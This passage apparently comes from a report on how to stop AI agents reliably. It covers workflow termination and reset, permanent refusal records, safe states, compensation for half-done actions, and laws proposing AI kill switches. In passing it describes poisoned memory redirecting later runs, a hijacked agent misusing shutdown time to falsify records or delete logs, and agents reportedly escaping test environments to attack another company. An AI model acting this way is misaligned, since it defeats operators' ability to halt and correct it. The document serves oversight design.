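- Schedules and webhooks: a timer starts a run at a set time. A webhook, which is a message that an outside service sends when something happens, starts one in response to an event such as a customer's reply.
- Memory: a new run reads notes or instructions that an earlier run saved, and takes up the unfinished job from them.

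Companies want all six because, without them, a machine that fails overnight leaves customers waiting until someone notices. Temporal's *Activity Timeouts* page points developers to a tutorial in which they kill a refund agent mid-task, once without Temporal and once with it, and check which of its context, memory and state survive. Their survival helps a customer who is owed the money, but an operator who kills the agent to prevent a wrong refund does not want them to survive.

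Memory is the hardest of these routes to close because the run that reads it may be legitimate. A complaint might contain the sentence "this shop never checks delivery photographs", which the orchestrator saves as a shop rule. The operator terminates that run, but a week later another run reads the rule while handling a different customer's complaint. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents whose saved state shapes their later behaviour, describes how this kind of poisoned memory can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended. The survey classified 435 works and found more research on storing and retrieving state than on governing it or giving it up. That doesn't show how common the problem is, but a developer who wants to remove a terminated run's influence will probably find fewer ready-made tools than one who wants to preserve it.

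### Cancel, terminate and reset

Temporal's *Cancellation* documents three commands that interrupt a workflow:

- Cancel adds a request to the workflow's history and schedules the workflow's code to respond. The code can clean up first, and Temporal doesn't force it to stop.
- Terminate ends the workflow at once and gives its code no chance to respond. Temporal advises using it only on a workflow that is stuck and can't be cancelled.
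- Reset terminates the current execution and starts a new one from a chosen point in its history.

Reset also works on a workflow that has ended, whatever its final status, according to a reply in the forum thread *Terminated vs Restarted*. The new execution copies only the history up to the chosen point and continues from there with the current version of the code. A developer can therefore fix a bug and carry on without losing the progress made before that point.

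The user who opened that thread noticed that a search for terminated workflows also returned ones that were running again. Both records were accurate, since the old execution was still terminated and the new one was separate. The first event in the new history contains the original execution's identifier, so a program can search for successors, but a plain list of terminated workflows doesn't show which jobs are running again.

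Some operators terminate workflows with a plan to bring them back. In another thread, *Can tctl workflow reset-batch work on closed workflows?*, a user proposed terminating all corrupted workflows "as a first aid" and resetting some of them later, and a respondent confirmed that a bulk reset works on closed workflows. Here "terminated" means something close to "paused". *Resetting Workflows* describes the same arrangement in the hosted service of Mistral, an AI company, where a reset creates a new run under the old execution's identifier.

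A reset can also cause the customer to be paid twice. If someone resets the coat workflow to a point before the refund order, the new history lacks the provider's answer, so the workflow orders the $240 refund again, just as a resumed LangGraph node repeats its actions. Here too, an idempotency key at the provider would limit the damage.

Terminating a workflow also doesn't end everything it started. A reply in *Improvements to “terminate if running” docs* compares termination to SIGKILL and warns that the workflow's activities may still be running on a worker, because Temporal doesn't notify the worker.

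### A new run under an old name

An instance is one execution of an agent, with its own process or run identifier. An identity is whatever stays the same from one instance to the next, such as a name, a role or a job. Temporal's *Workflow Id and Run Id* distinguishes the two. The developer chooses the Workflow ID, usually something with a business meaning, such as an order number, and Temporal generates a new Run ID for each execution. Retries, recurring schedules and resets produce new Run IDs under the same Workflow ID. Only one execution with a given Workflow ID can be open at a time, but another may start once it closes.

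A block on the old Run ID therefore never matches the successor. Khan's gate has this weakness, because it cancels one run and treats the next run's refund as new. A block on the Workflow ID would work better if the shop used order numbers. Temporal offers three rules for reusing the ID of a closed workflow:

- Allow Duplicate, the default, permits a new execution however the last one ended.
- Allow Duplicate Failed Only permits one unless the last execution completed.
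- Reject Duplicate permits none.

The middle rule prevents a completed refund from running twice, but it allows a terminated refund to run again. Temporal intends the rule for re-running work that failed, timed out, or was cancelled or terminated.

Reject Duplicate comes closest to a permanent refusal, but it has two gaps. First, it checks only the closed executions that Temporal still retains. If Temporal retains them for 30 days and the operator terminates the coat workflow on 1 June, a new one could start under the same ID in early July. A reply in the forum thread *Retention and duplicate workflow policy* confirms this and links to an open proposal to separate the retention period from the period for rejecting duplicates. Second, each request to start a workflow sets its own policy, so a later request can choose a different one, as Temporal notes in its developer reference. An hourly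 job that uses the default policy would start the workflow that the operator meant to block.

### Retirement in L3M and the Agent Operating System

In L3M, an Amazon runtime by Eisenach and colleagues, killing an agent's process doesn't retire the agent. The runtime computes a status such as "running" or "asleep" from the agent's records instead of storing it, so an agent whose process someone has killed should count as asleep. A background program wakes sleeping agents when a timer fires or mail arrives, and the next start closes whatever the dead process left open. Only retirement prevents the agent from waking again, because it deletes the agent's grant.

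A retired agent's persona and forks can still outlast it. A persona is a shared set of instructions and lasting memories that several agents may use, so the shop could retire a payment agent and start another with the same persona under a new name. Only a person can publish changes to the shared version, which limits what a faulty agent can pass on through it. A fork is a new agent that starts from some point in an existing agent's log, with the conversation up to that point and a grant no wider than the original's. If someone forked the payment agent at 9:58 and retired the original at 10:00, the fork would keep running unless it was one of the original's descendants.

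In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a draft that extends their earlier proposal, Sharma and Shah (2026) separate an agent's identity from its instances so that the agent keeps its authority and audit trail when it restarts. This is useful after a crash, but when an operator deliberately stops an instance, the authority remains available to the next one, so the operator has to revoke it as well.

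Sharma and Shah's list of states separates deliberate stops from failures, a distinction that recovery software usually lacks. TERMINATED means that a policy or a person in authority deliberately stopped the work, and no other state may follow it. FAILED means that the work couldn't be completed, and it may lead to a new "intent", their term for a recorded objective. Recovery software could use these states to restart failed work without restarting work that was deliberately stopped. However, TERMINATED closes only one intent, and the state rules don't prevent someone from submitting the same task, such as a refund, as a new intent. Sharma and Shah present the architecture without a large-scale test, so it is unknown how well the distinction would work in a running system.

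### The reset rule for emergency stops

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) requires a machine's emergency stop to stay in force until a person deliberately resets it. Until then, no start command may work on whatever was stopped, and the reset itself must not start the machine. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, too, releasing the stop device only permits a restart. The regulation also requires that a machine not start unexpectedly when its power or network connection returns. The equivalent for an agent runtime is to check for stops in force before it resumes anything after a reboot.

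At the refund desk, the stop button could put a hold on the complaint, and the hourly job would skip held complaints. This design could easily break the machinery rule. Suppose a manager clears the hold at 14:20 to read the file, and the hourly job picks the complaint up at 15:00. Clearing the hold has then restarted work on the complaint, 40 minutes later. A queue could cause the same problem if it stored messages during the hold and delivered them when the hold ended. Clearing a hold should leave the complaint idle until someone separately orders a start, and start requests that arrive in the meantime should fail.

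IDEC, which sells emergency-stop switches, quotes another clause of the standard that requires a machine's instructions to tell users to look for the reason for the stop before they release the button. IDEC also recommends letting each worker put a personal padlock on a pressed button, so that nobody can reset it while a colleague is inside the machine. In software, the operator and the fraud team could each place a hold on a complaint, which would stay stopped until both had removed their holds.

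The comparison with an emergency stop has limits. ISO notes that an emergency stop doesn't count as a way to prevent unexpected start-up, which needs separate measures. A runtime can also start the same agent on another server that isn't connected to the button, whereas a machine stays in one place. Finally, an irrevocable termination has no reset, unlike an emergency stop, which is meant to be reset eventually.

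### Ending the coat refund for good

Suppose that at 22:40 the operator decides that no agent may resume this refund. To make that decision stick, the runtime has to do more than end the run:

1. It changes the desired state first, by telling every supervisor and controller that this agent should no longer exist. If it killed the process first, a replacement could be running before the instruction arrived.
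2. It writes a permanent refusal record for "refund:order-5512". Everything that can start or resume work has to consult this record, including the schedule, the queue, the reset command and the program that loads checkpoints.
3. It disables the triggers. It takes the complaint off the hourly job's list, removes the queued job, cancels timers and webhooks, and sets aside any notes that the run saved for later runs.
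4. It ends the processes, revokes the credentials and installs the fences.
5. It requires a new authorisation for any successor. A named person must approve the new run, which gets its own credentials and a link to the old one.

At 23:00 the hourly job runs and skips the complaint. If a forgotten copy of the schedule on a backup server tries to trigger a new run through the runtime, the refusal record will block that run. The record covers triggers nobody knew about, as long as they go through the runtime. A developer who starts the agent by hand on a laptop bypasses the record, and then only a check at the payment provider can stop the refund.

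The shop has to choose carefully what the record blocks. A run identifier is too narrow, and so is a complaint number, since the customer can write again and get a new one. The customer's name is too broad, because it would block a later honest claim about another parcel. The order number combined with the action fits this case, but an agent with a vaguer job, such as "keep the inbox tidy", may have no identifier that covers exactly the work to be blocked.

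Ordinary maintenance can also erase a refusal. If the shop's database fails at midnight and an engineer restores the 22:00 backup, the refusal recorded at 22:40 is lost and the complaint is open again. The runtime should therefore store refusals separately and reapply them after any restore, before the schedule starts.

### What irrevocability costs

The operator may have terminated a run by mistake. If the courier photographed the coat on a neighbour's doorstep, the customer is owed $240 and the shop has permanently blocked the run that was about to pay it. Fixing this takes only one new authorisation. But if an operator terminates 300 runs by mistake and each approval takes two minutes, approving them all takes ten hours, whereas one bulk reset in Temporal could restart them all.

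Termination wastes more work on a long job than on a refund. An agent that has spent three days reconciling accounts may have most of a useful answer when someone terminates it. A successor could read the old results as plain data under its own authorisation, which would save the work without restoring the terminated agent's authority. But the results may also contain whatever misled the first agent, so a person should check them first.

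Permanence may also make people hesitate to press the button. ISO requires designers to build an emergency stop so that nobody has to weigh the consequences before using it, but an operator who knows that pressing it destroys three days of work will weigh them. The shop can avoid this by having the button place an immediate hold, and letting someone decide whether to make the termination permanent after finding out what went wrong. Automatic recovery can stay on for crashes and timeouts, where nobody has decided to end the work.

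### Keeping the record of a run that can't return

Investigators will want to know what the payment agent ordered, which instructions it had read and who stopped it. Keeping a log of this doesn't conflict with irrevocability, because a log can't take actions such as issuing a refund. Eisenach and colleagues keep an agent's log even after a later clean-up deletes its inbox and its copy of the persona. Sharma and Shah don't let retries erase earlier failed attempts.

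According to Temporal's command reference, the terminate command ends a workflow and keeps its history, while the delete command removes both, first terminating the workflow if it is still running. Deletion can make a return easier, because Reject Duplicate works by finding the closed execution. Once that execution is deleted, presumably nothing blocks a new one with the same ID. A company that runs its own Temporal server can have it copy old histories to separate storage when the retention period ends, according to Temporal's glossary, but these copies don't block reuse of an ID because the reuse rules check only what the server itself still retains.

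A shop may still have to delete a customer's messages, for instance under privacy law. It can keep the refusal record if that record holds only an order number, a time, a reason and the name of the person who decided. Temporal warns developers against putting personal information in Workflow IDs, because the system stores them in plain text and shows them in its logs. The same caution applies to a record the shop intends to keep forever.

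## When is an immediate stop dangerous?

A permanent refusal keeps a terminated run from resuming, but it doesn't repair what the run left half done. If the operator kills the payment agent just after the provider accepts the $240 refund, the agent won't have recorded the payment in the shop's ledger. The next morning an employee finds an open complaint with no refund recorded and pays by hand, so the customer receives $480. If the operator had stopped the agent two seconds later, the employee would have seen the first payment.

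### Safe states

In a chemical plant, a badly timed stop can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. A reactor may hold material that is hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction, and the running process controls these conditions. Perez explains that cutting the power or closing a valve without accounting for them can let the reaction run out of control or release toxic gas. Engineers therefore decide the order of shutdown in advance. When a sensor reading crosses a threshold, an automatic system brings the plant to a defined safe state. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards that state.

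A system is in a safe state when people can leave it stopped without causing harm. In an agent deployment, the system includes whatever the agent was controlling. The refund desk is in a safe state when the provider has accepted or refused every order, the ledger matches the provider's records, and a person has taken over the complaint.

Other tasks need different safe states. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat. Killing the agent could leave the oven on, so the safe state requires the oven to be off. For an agent that runs a vaccine freezer, the safe state requires the freezer to stay on. An agent that moves a shop's customer records to a new database is safe to stop when every program uses the same complete copy, old or new. If the agent stops halfway, the shop may write new orders to one database and look for them in the other.

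Designers can make an oven default to a safe state, as the chemical plant does, by having it accept only heating commands that expire after a minute. The oven then turns itself off if the agent stops. The same rule would spoil vaccines in a refrigerator, because the cooling would also turn off.

A state can also be safe for only a limited time. The refund desk can stay closed overnight with little harm, but after a month some honest customers will have waited far too long for their money.

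### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. According to Schneider Electric, a risk assessment determines which of them a machine needs.

- Category 0 immediately removes power from the actuators, the parts that move the machine. Universal Robots' *Glossary* warns that a robot can leave its programmed path during such a stop, because each joint brakes as fast as it can.
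- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled halt, then removes it.
- Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

An agent's actuators are its tools, and its "power" is the authority to use them. Killing the payment agent's process switches off the controller, but the background service can still send orders, so this is not quite a category 0 stop. In a true category 0 stop, the gate and the provider would immediately refuse every request from the run, whether or not its processes had ended.

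In a category 1 stop, the payment agent would take no new complaints, finish recording the current refund, and then lose its credentials and its process. A category 2 stop is a pause that leaves the agent with its memory, process and token. wenglor's *Stop Category* notes that category 2 is not allowed for shutdown in the event of danger. The same rule would suit agents, because a paused agent still has everything it needs to do harm if someone or something resumes it. A pause is fine while a manager considers an approval.

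One machine can use all three stop categories. On Universal Robots' arms, the red emergency button triggers a category 1 stop, which gives the robot time to halt under control. A light curtain, which detects a person approaching, typically triggers category 2. A fault triggers category 1 or 0, and the company's glossary lists faults in the safety-related parts of the control system among the causes of category 0. A controlled stop may fail when the control system it relies on is faulty, just as a graceful shutdown may fail when it relies on an agent that has been hijacked.

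Machines can keep moving for a while without power. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* tells people to stay out of the area while a machine coasts to a halt. At the refund desk, an order already on the network is like a coasting machine. Nobody should pay the customer by hand until the provider has confirmed what happened to that order.

### Undoing part of a job

Database transactions solve one version of this problem. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) defines a transaction as a group of actions that either all take effect or have no effect, and whose results survive failures once it commits. If the operator kills the payment agent while it is moving $240 from the refund budget to the list of refunds, the database discards the unfinished change.

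The shop's database can't discard a payment at another company, though. Gray separates "protected" actions, such as database changes, which the system can undo, from "real" actions, such as dispensing cash, which it can't. A compensating transaction is a further action that corrects the result of a mistaken real action, just as accountants add a correcting entry instead of altering the books.

The saga pattern applies this to long jobs. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing harmful tool calls, credits the pattern to Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987). A saga splits a job into steps that are separate transactions and pairs them with compensating actions. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the steps that have finished. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* adds a "pivot", the point of no return. Once the pivot succeeds, the system must complete the remaining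 steps, so they have to be safe to repeat.

A refund could be a saga with four steps:

1. Mark the complaint "refund in progress". To compensate, remove the mark.
2. Enter $240 in the ledger as "pending". To compensate, add a cancelling entry.
3. Send the refund order with an idempotency key. This is the pivot.
4. Change the ledger entry to "paid", and retry until this succeeds.

If the operator presses stop after the second step, the shop should undo both steps. After the third, it should finish the fourth, because leaving the ledger wrong won't bring the money back. If the stop comes during the third step, someone has to ask the provider whether that step went through. The "pending" entry shows that someone needs to ask, and the agent in the opening example failed to record one.

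Compensation is harder than restoring an old copy because other agents may have changed the data since. Suppose the refund reduces a $1,000 budget to $760, and another agent then refunds a different customer $100, leaving $660. Restoring the budget to $1,000 would erase the second refund from it. Adding back $240 gives the correct $900. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* warns of this overwriting and notes that compensation can itself fail. It recommends recording progress, making each undo step safe to repeat, and alerting a person when retries don't work.

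Some effects can't be compensated at all. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which classifies agents' actions by how reversible they are, counts an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if it would cost too much. Publishing a customer's address and deleting the only copy of a file are irreversible. So is sending an email once the customer has read it, because a correction can't undo their having read it. A refund is in between, because the shop can ask for the $240 back but the customer may refuse.

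*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying actions in advance as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and requiring explicit permission for the last kind. Microsoft advises putting irreversible steps after all the critical checks. At the refund desk, this means searching for a delivery photograph before ordering the refund.

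Few agent systems can do any of this. In their survey of agents with lasting memory, Ding and colleagues found that rollback was the rarest capability, and that undoing effects in the outside world was rarer still. They point out that a system can undo an action later only if it records the necessary information when it acts. Loading an old checkpoint removes the agent's memory of the refund but doesn't reverse the refund itself.

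### The case for always pulling the plug

In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) argue against giving components a gentle way to stop. In their design, the only way to stop a component is to crash it, and the only way to start it is to run its recovery procedure. The off switch, such as SIGKILL, uses none of the component's own code, so it works even if that code is faulty.

"Crash-Only Software" argues that every program will crash sooner or later and has to survive it, so a separate shutdown procedure adds more code and more bugs. Recovery code is hard to test because it usually runs only in emergencies, but a crash-only system runs it at every start. A clean shutdown isn't necessarily faster either. In a casual comparison, a Red Hat Linux machine took 104 seconds to shut down cleanly and restart, but only 75 seconds to restart after a crash, and it lost no important data.

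A program is safe to kill suddenly only if it keeps its important data in separate stores that survive crashes. Its requests need a time limit and a note of whether they are safe to repeat, and its components should hold resources only on leases. The refund desk could come close to meeting these requirements with its "pending" entry, its idempotency key and a lookup at the provider. The operator could then kill the payment agent at any moment, and another program could work out what had happened to the $240.

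Candea and Fox limit their proposal to systems inside one data centre that handle mostly short tasks and mostly repeatable requests. Many agents fall outside these limits because they work for days and deal with other companies. The proposal also excludes components that do the wrong thing instead of failing, so it wouldn't cover a hijacked payment agent. SIGKILL would still end that agent, but recovery wouldn't identify which of its refunds were wrong. After a deliberate stop, recovery also has to repair the records without resuming the run.

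Even so, the central argument holds for agents. Machines lose power and nodes fail whether or not anyone presses a stop button, so a refund desk is already unsafe if a sudden kill would leave it in disorder. A grace period can save work and spare people from making repairs, but the shop shouldn't depend on it to keep its ledger correct. Physical processes are different because no recovery program can undo a gas release.

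### How long should the agent get?

Some invented numbers show how the half-done work that a longer grace period saves compares with the harm it allows. Suppose each stop catches the payment agent in the middle of a refund, and a half-done refund costs the shop $30 in staff time to sort out. If the agent is misbehaving, it instead orders a wrong $240 refund every two seconds until the grace period ends. With `p` as the chance that the agent is misbehaving, the average cost of a stop is:

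`(1 − p) × share left half done × $30 + p × wrong refunds × $240`

| Grace period | Refunds left half done, per 100 stops of a sound agent | Wrong refunds by a misbehaving agent | Average cost if p is 1% | Average cost if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 0 | $30 | $27 |
| 2 seconds | 40 | 1 | $14 | $35 |
| 5 seconds | 15 | 2 | $9 | $52 |
| 10 seconds | 3 | 5 | $13 | $121 |
| 30 seconds | 1 | 15 | $36 | $360 |

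A five-second wait is the cheapest choice in the table at 1%, but at 10% any wait costs more than it saves. Waiting stops being worth its cost at about 7%, or at about 13% if repairs cost $60 instead of $30.

The grace period should depend on why the operator is stopping the agent, which the operator often knows. Before a routine software update, the chance of misbehaviour is close to zero, so 30 seconds is reasonable. If the agent has started paying strangers, the chance is close to one and it should get no grace period. The dashboard therefore needs two stop buttons, or at least a prompt for the reason, much as the robot arm responds differently to a light curtain and a fault.

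If a fence refuses new refund orders from the moment the operator presses stop, there are no more wrong refunds and waiting does little harm. But an agent that can still edit the ledger or delete files directly can do damage during the wait.

The operator should skip the grace period when they have reason to suspect the agent and it could still do something that is difficult or impossible to compensate for. If abandoning the work would be dangerous, as when the agent controls a reactor, a trusted controller should take over and carry out the shutdown.

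### Cleaning up after an untrusted agent

A clean-up handler is code that runs when someone asks a program to stop. At the refund desk, it could wait for the provider's answer and update the ledger. But a hijacked agent could misuse the time this allows, for example by marking a false refund as approved or deleting its log.

Asking the model to undo its own work is also unreliable. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) points out that the model has to infer the right undo operation, and the data for it, from its conversation and the tools' descriptions. Retries complicate the conversation and make mistakes more likely. The paper raises a similar objection to SagaLLM, a framework that relies on model prompts to find the compensating action for each operation.

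STRATUS, another system that *POLAR* describes, keeps a stack of the actions it has taken and has a separate "Undo Agent" reverse them. This separation helps against a faulty worker only if the worker can't alter the stack. Restate, which sells durable-execution software, has the runtime carry out the compensation when a workflow fails. A buyer should check whether an operator's kill counts as a failure, because if it doesn't, the compensation may never start.

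For the refund desk, the best choice is a small conventional program that runs outside the agents. It would read the gate's log and the provider's list of refunds, apply the saga's rules, and pass unclear cases to a person. It shouldn't rely on the payment agent's account of its own actions.

The program also needs its own credentials, because the stop revokes the agent's, and cancelling an order, like placing one, usually requires permission. In the five-plane architecture, a policy that authorises an action also authorises its compensation. However, the architecture's designers acknowledge that current runtimes fall furthest short of the design on rollback.

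Whoever controls the clean-up program can make a stop cause new harm. Perez recounts that in 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, built to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. The refund desk's agents should therefore be unable to change the clean-up program, its rules or the logs it reads.

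## What do laws and official guidance require about stopping AI?

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act, which Perez quotes, requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Few other rules require even that much, and most texts that mention a "kill switch" are still proposals.

### Rules and guidance in place

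The legal category "high-risk" covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The refund desk probably falls outside it, so the shop could lawfully run its agents without a stop button.

Article 14 clearly covers the execution claim for systems in the category. Whether it also covers authority depends on what "safe state" means. If an unsettled refund order makes a state unsafe, the stop button has to deal with orders in transit as well as processes. Perez objects that such requirements rarely specify what counts as a safe state, who may stop the system and when, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Article 14 also has no rule on restarting, although the EU's machinery rules have one for emergency stops.

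The Act as adopted in 2024 applied this duty to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those built into regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company that relies on the duty should check the Act's current text for the date that applies to its system.

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. The term seems to mean that the service stops running, though work it has handed to another company can continue.

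In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. One item from January 2023, MANAGE 2.4, calls for organisations to have ways of overriding or deactivating a system that behaves outside its intended use, and to assign responsibility for doing so. This item too concerns execution, and it sets no test for leftover credentials or queued work.

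### California's order and what followed

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to a 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis, a later bill, SB 53, would have required developers to disclose information about their ability to shut down a model, but would not have required them to have that ability.

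Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that his executive order gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes in the law. The order seeks advice on a kill switch for frontier models, the most capable ones, and an independent organisation would verify the switch's effectiveness on an ongoing basis, according to *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026). *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (CBS News, 2026) notes that the order itself does not require a shutoff.

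Recommendations published on 18 November would require AI companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and would let California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could use that power if a company refused to contain a system itself, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The recommendations are not yet law, but legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to pursue "real shutdown authority".

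Ongoing verification could produce better evidence than any status label, but only for the claims the verifier tests. A developer could show that its model goes offline on command without ever examining the credentials its customers' agents hold. The verifier's independence matters too. A staff member at METR, an auditor, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The panel suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies would no longer choose their own.

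### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) sets out detailed shutdown duties. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsor the bill, H.R. 9917, which was introduced on 23 July 2026.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million. A company falls under it if it operates such technology, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to be able to do four things:

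- stop inference, which is the process by which a model produces its output;
- end users' access to the technology;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the technology down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after a "covered incident". These incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and a loss of control. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify this through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

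If the department orders the shutdown of the model behind the refund desk, the developer can truthfully confirm the shutdown, and an honest audit will find the same, even if the shop's background service is still resending the $240 order. The bill covers the record claim and the model's part of the execution claim, but not the authority that agents have left with other companies. The shop could withdraw that authority, but it is not a covered company.

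The bill also sets no conditions for restarting a model, not even a requirement that the company show it has fixed the cause. Preserving the weights helps investigators, but it leaves the company able to restart the model.

The definition of a covered incident has another gap: it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This could exclude the incident that prompted much of the support for the bill, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Lawyers could disagree about whether the attack was still part of the test once it reached another company's servers, and that would be hard to settle during an emergency.

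*Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) describes two other bills before Congress, the AI Emergency Button Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act, both from September. Under the Stop Rogue AI Act, NIST would develop standards for controlling agents. This bill could matter most for the refund desk, because the standards could cover credentials and delegated work. S. 5417, a Senate bill, is another recent proposal for an AI kill switch. Each bill will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

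| Text | Status | What it provides | Claims it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | law, with later dates proposed for high-risk duties | people can halt a high-risk system in a safe state | execution, and perhaps authority |
| Korea's Framework Act | law | emergency shutdown of a service | execution |
| NIST framework, MANAGE 2.4 | voluntary | ways to deactivate a system, and someone responsible | execution |
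| California's September order | in effect, but imposes no shutoff | recommendations on a verified kill switch | depends on the law that follows |
| AI Kill Switch Act | bill | ability to shut down a model, federal orders, audit | record, and execution of the model |

### Forty legal texts and 1,213 incidents

Perez surveyed 40 laws, policies and other instruments for governing AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems. None of the 40 fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when operation may resume.

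Perez also asked how often anyone stops a harmful AI system in practice. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, using a protocol that Perez had fixed in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, Perez found no sign that anyone had stopped the system.

Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, the analysis found that the legal or institutional power to act was mostly lacking for informational, economic and societal harms. For physical harms and for agents, it was mostly the technical means that were lacking. This favours a duty to maintain the ability to stop, as in the AI Kill Switch Act, over only a power to order a stop, because ordering a company to stop an agent achieves little if the company has no way of doing it.

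The 80% figure is not a failure rate for stop buttons, because every case in the collection involved harm. A stop that worked before anything went wrong would probably not appear, and other stops may have gone unreported. Using two models reduces the chance that a result reflects one model's quirks, but both may misread the same vague report in the same way. Whether somebody could have stopped a system is also a judgment about events that never happened. The contrast between agents and informational harms is more useful than the exact percentage, though it depends on the same judgments.

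### From chips to software

A legal order also has to reach someone who can carry it out. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise et al., 2026) describes "intervention levels" that range from hardware and buildings through communications to software. Each level has at least one "intervention owner" with technical control of the switch, which may not be the company that developed the AI.

Each level also allows both narrow and broad stops. An infrastructure operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and a network operator can block one address or cut the connections among many. Applied to the refund desk, the levels might look like this:

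| Level | Who could act | Narrow stop | Broad stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and buildings | data-centre operator | disconnect one chip | cut power to the site | the same model at another site |
| Network | network provider | block one address | cut many connections | work on machines behind the block |
| Model service | model developer | suspend the shop's account | withdraw the model from everyone | queued refunds and emails |
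| Agent runtime | the shop | end one run | close the whole refund desk | orders the provider has already received |
| Payment account | payment provider | refuse one run's orders | refuse all the shop's orders | the confirmation email |

The narrow stops at the bottom two levels come closest to what the operator wants for the coat refund. A data-centre operator could halt thousands of unrelated businesses without removing the $240 order from the queue.

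The right level of intervention depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking an address or restricting an account could stop a criminal who uses a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several broader interventions at once, and more coordination. Before issuing an order, officials would need to know where the incident comes from, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, and how to verify the result. Hugging Face did not know where the intrusion into its own systems came from when it halted it.

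An order can also have a much broader effect than its wording requires. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A method of bypassing safeguards had prompted the order. Anthropic trained a filter against that method and then restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. Restoring access thus depended on evidence that the company had dealt with a known problem, a step that the legal texts on stopping AI almost entirely omit.

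### Should the law require a kill switch?

Rep. Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act this year because advanced models are already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Lawmakers who support the bill cite the OpenAI incident as evidence that safety planning can't rely on voluntary commitments (TechRepublic, *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls the bill a "commonsense safeguard" for human control (MacKenzie, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*). A legal duty would also make companies build and maintain the controls before they need them.

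Kay (2026), in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, reports that the switch might not be technically feasible. This objection is weak for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, since Anthropic withdrew two models within its own service. It is much stronger for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't switch off copies on other people's machines. Lieu's argument refers to closed-weight models, whose weights companies don't release.

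A switch that works can also cause harm. McEachran warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and advises organisations to plan for one. The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by directing the department to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a model down or moving users to a backup or an earlier version, and to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure. But it gives a company little relief from a mistaken order. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the department then has five days to reply, while the shutdown stays in force. A company that files at the last moment could wait a week and would then have to go to court.

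Anthropic accepted in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Perez thinks the phrase "kill switch" hides this dispute over who may stop a system and on what evidence, because it makes stopping AI sound like an engineering problem. Perez would require a capacity to stop an agent at each place where someone can halt it, emergency power for officials over infrastructure, and access to the evidence for supervisors and independent evaluators. A second set of safeguards would apply when the stop fails.

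Even a simple, clearly marked stop button does not help if nobody presses it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the legally required stop button beside them, which anyone was allowed to use. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

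## Which lifecycle guarantees should a safety case require?

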